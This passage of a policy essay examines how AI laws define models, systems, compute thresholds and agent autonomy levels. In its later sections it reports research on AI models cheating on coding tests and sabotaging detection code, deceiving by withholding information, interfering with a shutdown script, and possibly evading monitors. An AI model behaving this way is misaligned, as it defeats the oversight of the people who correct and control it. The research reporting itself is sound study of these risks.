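The court considered what the developers had added, including their changes to the model's instructions, the app's safety settings and how the app shaped conversations. It treated these choices as evidence that the developers had deliberately encouraged explicit exchanges. Because the cause lay in the system, the developers could have fixed it by rewriting the instructions or adding a filter, without help from the company that trained the model.

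Some faults lie in the model instead. Suppose a model has memorised people's private addresses from its training data. An app developer can filter out the addresses it knows about, but only someone who can retrain or alter the model can remove addresses from its parameters. If a law required only the app developer to fix the problem, the same addresses might still appear in every other app built on that model.

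Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between model and system for neural networks, based on training. Under their definition, an AI model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to use them. A system adds an interface, its configuration and any other components.

| Component | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Model |
| Small trained add-on that adjusts a model's behaviour | Model |
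| Standing instructions given to the model | System |
| Database that the model searches | System |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Usually system, but unclear if the filter is itself trained |

This would make AlienChat's fault a system fault, as the court found. It would also help a company that adds a trained component to someone else's model, because the company would know it had changed the model and might have taken on a model provider's duties. It wouldn't settle how large a change must be to create a new model, for which the Commission uses a threshold of computing power.

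Sun and colleagues want the Commission to adopt their distinction in its guidelines, which would not require amending the Act. They accept that companies may package a model with filters and sell the bundle as a "model", but they would still hold the seller to a model provider's duties.

Practical harm from the blurred terms is harder to show than the confusion. The Shanghai court decided the case under criminal law and didn't need an official definition of "model". Clearer terms might have made the case simpler to argue, but there is no sign that they would have changed the verdict.

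### Shared words, different scopes

Without the OECD, governments would probably have written less compatible definitions. Walker identifies four competing approaches to defining AI in American federal policy during Donald Trump's first term. A definition that compares a machine with human thought, as the 2018 defence act's did, would have given companies and inspectors very little to test. The OECD's wording at least lets a company that sells recruitment software in Colorado, Texas and the EU start with one description of what each law covers.

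But the company can't assume that the answer will be the same everywhere. The disagreement over chess programs shows that two bodies can use nearly identical text and draw the boundary in different places, because each jurisdiction produces its own guidelines, memoranda and eventually court decisions. The shared wording still makes those decisions easier to compare and helps regulators borrow each other's solutions.

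Copying the OECD's wording has caused more problems with "model" and "system", because the OECD did not design these terms to divide responsibility between companies. It states that its definition deliberately leaves out liability and that governments may need to add criteria when they apply it. SAE gave lawmakers a similar warning about using its driving levels. The OECD is at fault for giving "model" several meanings, but the EU's legislators chose to attach legal duties to the word without defining it.

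The EU's drafters could have done better with what was known at the time. In October 2023, before the EU completed its Act, President Biden issued an executive order that defined "AI system" and "AI model" separately, in definitions the U.S. Code reproduces. It called an AI model "a component of an information system" that uses computational techniques to turn inputs into outputs. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Its wording would not have settled whether a trained filter belongs to the model, but it did make the model one part of a larger system. The EU could have put the same distinction in Article 3 instead of leaving it to a recital.

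## Do numerical definitions of frontier models hold up?

The official definition of an AI system covers everything from credit scorecards to chatbots, so lawmakers who wanted extra duties for the few most capable models identified them by the number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used in training. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

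### Why lawmakers counted operations

A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. By contrast, a test for dangerous abilities needs a finished model, and experts may disagree about the result.

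The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes universities and most small firms, because training on that scale is expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell short of the threshold, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an Anthropic statement on Willison's blog (2025). Without a number, legislators would probably have written a phrase such as "highly capable general-purpose model" and left each company to decide whether its own product qualified.

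### The wording

| Law | Threshold | Does later training count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" above 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Yes, up to release; Recital 111 lists fine-tuning and generating synthetic data |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
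| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Not stated |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Amendments in 2026 replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

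In Europe, a model that crosses the numerical threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California defines frontier models by its threshold, and no agency can add a model that falls below it.

California's wording leaves a gap when a second company fine-tunes a model. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a start-up adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold, so read literally, neither firm qualifies. In Europe the first firm would already have duties, because its model exceeds 10²⁵. The start-up would not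 take them on, since the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation.

### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a detailed Chinese account, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far fewer operations. The operation count includes training after the initial text-prediction stage, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so California's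 rule on fine-tuning doesn't bring these models back within the state's definition.

This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. "Most" allows for such a model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models probably did exceed 10²⁶. But other duties depend on the individual model. The company must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, but not before releasing one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that model outperformed every model above the threshold.

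The practical loss is small so far, because Anthropic has long published reports on its new models anyway, but it could grow. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier while using no more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run, even without limiting the pace of its own research. Such a company would fall outside SB 53. It would have followed the text exactly and found better methods, so it would not have misused the definition.

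The European threshold should still catch Claude models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many fall in that range.

Kaplan's disclosure also weakens the claim that computation is hard to dispute. A developer can count its own operations, but outsiders have to infer them from prices, chips and performance. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and he lowered his estimate after the announcement. A regulator without access to a company's training records would also have to guess.

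### How quickly a threshold ages

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to the number of training operations, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year's rise in *b* therefore allows ln *F* to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, without loss of capability, reducing *F* by a factor of about six.

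A capability that took 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The number of operations needed would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below Europe's in about fifteen months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
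| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

The range is wide because the estimate of *k* is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. They get ninefold if they track the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest scores.

The slowest rate in the table comes from much smaller models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly under twofold a year.

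Small experiments may understate progress at the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs, and gives an invented example of a technique that yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. The sixfold calculation assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain is smaller in smaller runs, matching a 10²⁶ model would take more than a thirty-sixth of the computation, and the estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁴ would be too low.

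The calculation also assumes that the yearly rate holds steady, that one score can stand for a model's abilities, and that the final training run is what matters. The researchers left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because the stronger model's computation also contributes to the result. The EU counts some of that computation when a developer generates synthetic data, so the legal total may fall more slowly than estimated. A fixed number would still soon become outdated at every rate in the table except the slowest.

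### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of these thresholds can accept these criticisms. A threshold is a first filter, meant to identify who should be testing their models and reporting the results. The tests then distinguish more finely between models, so it matters more that the threshold identifies the right companies than the right models. Legislators can also change the threshold, and the EU's text lists algorithmic improvement as a reason to do so.

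Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to 机器之心, and its draft federal bill uses that figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in a post that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and said the costs would favour well-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

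His figure of 10²⁷ may be right for some companies' largest models, but it is a poor guide to where the frontier starts if Anthropic reached the frontier with less than a tenth of that. His worry about start-ups is better founded. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more firms whose models are nowhere near the best, while models with the capability that worried legislators can be trained with too little computation to meet it. Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover even more firms far from the frontier. A revenue test like California's protects small firms, though it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model.

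At a sixfold yearly gain, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would keep it useful for about fifteen months longer, roughly the time a legislature might take to pass the change. The procedure for revising the threshold therefore matters more than the number. The EU's drafters planned for this in 2024. California's law, written a year later, still gives no one the power to designate a strong model that falls below the threshold, a gap its drafters could have avoided.

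### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction instead

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model that always splits its probability equally among four tokens has a perplexity of four, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

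Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This is a proposed industry commitment, not a bill. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

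Perplexity avoids the ageing problem because it falls when a more efficient method improves prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers it to computation for that reason. Perplexity can also change quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a log-perplexity of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, leaving developers little time to agree on a limit.

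Kaplan supports using loss for research and forecasting but has three objections to using it as a limit. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. 机器之心 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's older models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index built on Ho and colleagues' method.

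| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Switching to perplexity would fix one gap in California's count of operations, but it would miss reinforcement learning, which the count includes.

His second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down or add a second training objective and still sell an excellent product, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

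In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. An auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and cases where nobody can say whether a change of method counts as gaming.

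Even honest developers would struggle to compare results. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a one-in-eight chance. The perplexity per token is eight for a model that treats the word as a single token, but two for a model that splits it into three tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble such a set.

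Kaplan's third objection is that capping pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous because it amplifies any flaw in the rewards. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest. This evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. It covers four models from one company, and the largest was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only when it recognised one. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

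Larsen and colleagues share several of these concerns but would still adopt the limit as part of a larger scheme. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods that the cap stopped them from using, then leap ahead once it was lifted or broken. They would therefore restrict that research as well.

Anthropic's counterproposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. These criteria would describe a dangerous model far better than a count of operations does, but a company could no longer predict from a planned model's size and training data whether the rules will apply.

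## Do levels of autonomy for AI agents repeat the pattern?

Training a model takes the same number of operations whether people later use it to answer questions in a chat window or to run commands on a company's servers. To describe that difference in use, researchers borrowed from the driving levels. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed scales for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They hoped to provide a common language, as the driving levels had. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted SAE's six levels directly in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) also uses levels from L0 to L5, and its L3 agent, like a Level 3 car, may ask a person to take over.

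These scales grade the autonomy of AI agents, but "agent" still had no standard definition in September 2026, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that uses a language model to decide which department should pay each invoice, then forwards the invoice there, fits OpenAI's definition because it does the job by itself. It doesn't fit Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the steps.

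### Four scales

Morris and colleagues rated a model's performance against skilled adults and added a separate six-level scale of autonomy: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. They thought greater ability "unlocks" higher autonomy, and in 2023 they marked the top level as not yet unlocked. They also said designers could choose less autonomy than a model's ability allowed. The abstract of the conference version, *Position* (2024), no longer mentions driving.

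Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from ability and define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they keep the model and its tools the same at every level.

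| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off |
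| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy, because it can only change a game, while Claude scores 3. A Waymo taxi scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but is less general than Claude. A single number would hide these differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale does repeat one fault of J3016, because level 4 covers systems that do everything "in certain circumstances" and so mixes operating conditions with the person's role.

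*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to follow, then which tool to run, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. An inspector can determine the level by reading the source code, without asking what the developer intended.

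Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise with an agent's level of autonomy, and that nobody should build agents at the highest level. They base this on sorting published claims about agents' benefits and harms, not on counting incidents, and they acknowledge that some benefits also rise with autonomy. Their comparison of levels is therefore an argument about what could go wrong, and it doesn't establish how much more often harm occurs at higher levels.

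### What official bodies have adopted

Singapore has gone furthest towards making one of these scales official. Its government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a version in May, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal.

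IMDA cites Feng and colleagues for its four modes of human involvement, which it describes but does not number. In the first, the agent proposes and a person approves every action. In another, the two collaborate. In a third, the agent seeks approval only at critical steps, and in the remaining mode it needs no approval, though people may audit its work afterwards.

IMDA also separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. It says that more autonomy makes an error more likely, while the scope of the agent's actions and how easily they can be reversed affect how much damage an error does.

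One of IMDA's case studies shows why assigning an agent a single level of autonomy can mislead. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for internal IT requests and gives it three levels of freedom, depending on the request. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

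In the United States, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work in February 2026: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None of these is a scale of autonomy. The identity research could still help investigators, who need to know which agent acted, and for whom, before its level of autonomy matters.

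The international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, already defines autonomy, but differently from most official texts. It describes a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention", as quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). ISO's robot vocabulary defines autonomy as performing intended tasks unaided. A warehouse robot that fetches boxes on its own could therefore be autonomous under the robot standard but not under the AI one.

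Changing the vocabulary takes time. In April 2024 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024), extended the schedule for the vocabulary's first amendment to 36 months, with a target publication date of October 2026. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to *Information technology*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. According to Mitchell and colleagues, companies began marketing agents built on language models as the next big advance only in late 2024, so the first amendment's 36-month schedule is longer than that market has existed.

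In the European Union, the AI Act's definition of an AI system already covers such agents, whether or not they ask for approval.

### One coding agent with approval on and off

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent plans the repair and writes code, but waits for the programmer to approve each command it proposes. After an hour of clicking "yes", the programmer turns approval off. The model, its tools and its permissions stay the same.

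| Scheme | Who or what determines the level | Approval on | Approval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Designers and users, within the model's ability | 3 or 4 | 5, if the agent is fit to work alone |
| Feng and colleagues | The developer, perhaps with an outside check | Unclear: 1 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy) | An assessor's judgement | Probably 2 | 4 or 5 |
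| Mitchell and colleagues | The program's code | Top level, or just below | Top level |
| IMDA | The organisation using the agent | Person approves every action | Person observes |

Feng and colleagues' scheme is hard to apply when approval is on. They say an agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, which suggests Level 1. But at Level 1 the user does the long-term planning, and here the agent does. A user who only approves or rejects actions is more like the approver at Level 4. When approval is off, the agent reaches Level 5 only if the programmer can do nothing except watch or stop it. If it still asks for a missing password, it is at Level 4.

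Mitchell and colleagues' scale has a similar ambiguity. The agent writes and runs new code whether approval is on or off, so it meets their description of the top level either way. However, they also say that a fully autonomous system has complete control, which the agent lacks while a person can refuse each command. Under the ISO/IEC definition, switching approval off doesn't make the agent autonomous unless it can also change its goal or intended domain.

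In all five schemes, human involvement decreases as the level rises, but not all of them treat higher levels as better or more dangerous. Feng and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that more autonomy makes a better agent. Morris and colleagues associate their top level with misalignment and concentrated power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend continuous monitoring and a way to override agents at level 4, and consider level 5 undesirable unless the agent is contained, aligned and limited in its abilities.

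The danger of switching approval off depends heavily on what the agent can reach. If the agent writes a command that deletes customer records from the live shop, a programmer who had to approve it might catch the mistake. On an isolated copy of the shop, the same command would do little harm with or without approval. IMDA's separate category for permissions captures this difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating captures part of it, but their three environments are simulated, physical and "mediated", where a person carries the agent's output into the world. Deleting a live database without approval fits none of these, because the database is neither simulated nor a physical object, and no person carries out the deletion.

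The setting can also change gradually. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reading a file needs no approval by default. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a system command can be permanent for that command or project. A user who approves these requests over several weeks gives the agent more and more freedom without ever choosing a new level. The agent does ask again if a previously approved kind of command looks suspicious.

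Requiring approval may add little safety, even when the requirement stays on. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky can be about as dangerous as one that needs none. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands may stop paying attention, much like a driver whose car has stopped correctly at hundreds of signs.

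### Measuring instead of assigning

Several researchers have proposed tests that don't rely on a developer's description. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. For example, a model that completed most one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and few of the sixteen-hour ones would score about four hours. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest this kind of measure as a proxy for goal complexity.

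Task length is the time a task would take a human, which differs from how long an agent runs. NIST was referring to running time when it said in February that agents can work autonomously "for hours". A fast agent might finish a four-hour human task in ten minutes, and a poor one might run all night and fail. A task-length score also measures ability, so it would be the same for the coding agent before and after the programmer switched approval off.

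*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. Level 1 requires, among other things, that an agent use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly, so a company couldn't move its agent to another level just by redescribing it. But an agent that succeeds 61% of the time isn't obviously more dangerous than one that succeeds 59%, and either could have access to a bank account.

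Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure an agent's autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required score, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, it tries again in later rounds, in which a person gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it succeeds. Its level depends on the least help it needed.

This test partly undoes their separation of autonomy from ability. An unreliable agent that never asks for help would fail the first round, so it couldn't be rated Level 5, even if its developer had designed it to run alone and customers used it that way. The test would therefore miss agents with a lot of freedom and little competence, the combination Bradshaw and colleagues warned about in military robots.

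Usage records would show more about how much freedom people give their agents. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. If a programmer approves 500 commands, rejects two and usually answers within a second, they are probably not checking the commands properly. The low rejection rate alone wouldn't prove this, because a very good agent would also get few rejections. The company could test it by occasionally inserting a harmless command that the programmer ought to refuse.

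### Should there be a shared scale now?

The best argument for a shared scale is that it would let people compare incidents. Suppose two companies each report that an agent deleted a customer's files. At the first, an employee approved the command, and at the second, nobody saw it. The first company may need to change how it presents requests for approval, while the second may need to restrict the agent's permissions. American crash reports became more useful once regulators separated supervised cars from driverless ones, and a similar distinction could improve reports about agents.

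A scale might also help users. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how much it would do. But users would learn more about that from a label such as "asks before every payment" than from "Level 3", and such a label doesn't require a scale.

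The main objection is that a scale based on the developer's design would repeat J3016's problem with design intent. If strict duties applied only to agents that work without approval, a company could add an "approve all" button and say that its users were in charge. This loophole would resemble the Level 2 loophole for cars but be easier to exploit, because a user can change an agent's role with one setting, while a driver can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 one.

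Feng and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which an outside body, such as a government agency or METR, would test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The developer would have to submit evidence that the agent stays within that level, and renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. This would be much stronger than SAE's reliance on manufacturers. But users often connect new tools themselves, so a certificate could become invalid the same day it was issued.

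For incident reports, it would be safer to record the facts behind a level: whether a person approved the action, how long they took, what the agent had permission to change and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Analysts could then classify the reports under any scale adopted later. If a report recorded only "Level 4", they couldn't tell whether a person had approved the harmful command.

Some companies may adopt a scale before officials agree on one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. It cites J3016 as an example of how such scales can form the basis of regulation. If companies build their approval procedures and records around the five levels, regulators will find them hard to replace, even though no law required them.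 Singapore's modes are still easy to change, because they are in a guidance document that IMDA revised within four months of its launch.

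## Have official definitions hidden distinctions that alignment research needs?

The proposed scales for AI agents mostly record how closely people supervise an agent. They don't record what the agent is trying to achieve, although an agent that asks permission for every payment could still have learned the wrong goal in training. This omission is part of a wider charge against official definitions, which has three premises:

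1. Alignment research depends on certain distinctions, such as the one between the goal that developers intended and the goal that a model learned.
2. Official vocabularies omit or merge these distinctions.
3. The omissions changed what people studied, tested or regulated.

Recent experiments show that the distinctions matter. Official texts vary a lot, and some newer ones include distinctions that older ones lacked. There is little evidence that the omissions held researchers back, but California's legal definition of a safety incident has already left out events that the law's author thinks it should have covered.

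### The intended objective and the learned one

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. They had rewarded it for getting the coin, but it had learned something closer to "go right". It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so the failure came from its goal rather than a lack of ability.

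Language models can learn unintended goals with worse consequences. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises, for example by making a test program exit early so it appeared to pass. Although nobody had trained the model to do anything else harmful, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts when the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating. The researchers had made cheating more likely by giving the model documents about the tricks and choosing exercises that allowed them, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products.

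The main AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has no term for this difference among its basic AI terms. In that standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an AI system generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", while an AI agent acts "to achieve its goals". Neither entry explains how an agent's goals relate to the human-defined objectives. Someone describing the CoinRun agent could call "get the coin" the human-defined objective and "go right" the agent's goal, but would have to draw that distinction themselves.

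The EU AI Act's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" can cover a learned goal, but it doesn't separate wanted goals from unwanted ones. An implicit objective could be one that the developers hoped for but never wrote down, or one they would be alarmed to discover. The Act also defines "intended purpose" as the use that a provider describes in its instructions and sales material. An investigator could compare that purpose with what the system actually pursues, but the Act has no term for a mismatch between them.

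### What a model can do and what it tends to do

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that they had reduced deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model by training it to consider written rules against deception before acting. In a broad set of tests, the rate at which it secretly withheld or distorted important information fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training targeted o3's propensity to deceive, not its ability, so a test of whether it could write a convincing lie might have given the same result before and after.

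Official scope definitions mostly concern capabilities. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and uses training computation as a proxy for those capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

Suppose two models are equally good at finding flaws in a company's network. One exploits a flaw only if its user asks for a security test, while the other does so whenever a locked file blocks its task. A rule based only on capability would put both in the same category.

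Starting with capability makes sense because a model that can't break into a network poses little threat to it, whatever the model's propensities, and a thief who steals a well-behaved model may be able to retrain it. Capability therefore works as a first filter for both accidents and misuse. Starting there becomes a problem only if developers never go on to test how the model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful.

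The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of systemic risk. Its propensities include misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to having goals changed. The code interprets legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The code therefore gives developers of the most capable models an official distinction between capabilities and propensities that the Act's own definitions lack.

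### Running unsupervised and having a goal of its own

A driverless train can run all day without supervision and do exactly what its operator wants. A supervised system can also act against its operator's wishes. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave the AI model o3 a series of maths problems, warned it that the computer would shut down partway through, and told it to allow the shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown script anyway. People disagree about the reason, and a strong tendency to finish tasks explains the result at least as well as a wish to survive. Under either explanation, the model pursued something that conflicted with its supervisors' direct instruction.

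ISO/IEC 22989 separates these two ideas more clearly than most official texts do. It uses "automation" for systems that work without human intervention under specified conditions, and reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use. By these definitions, the driverless train is automated but not autonomous. A third term, "heteronomy", covers systems under external control or oversight.

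Other official texts use "autonomy" for what ISO/IEC 22989 calls automation. In its vocabulary for ships, ISO (2022) applies the word to equipment that people have designed and verified to work without human assistance under certain conditions. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, collects several more definitions and points out that the ISO/IEC one contradicts those in which people set the goal in advance.

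| Official text | What makes a machine autonomous | Who chooses its goal |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, on AI | It can change its goal or domain of use without outside control | Possibly the machine |
| ISO's ship vocabulary | It is designed and verified to run without human assistance | Not stated |
| EU Machinery Regulation, on mobile machinery | Its safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement | Not stated |
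| NIST's framework for unmanned systems | It can sense, plan and act to achieve its goals | A human operator, or another system |

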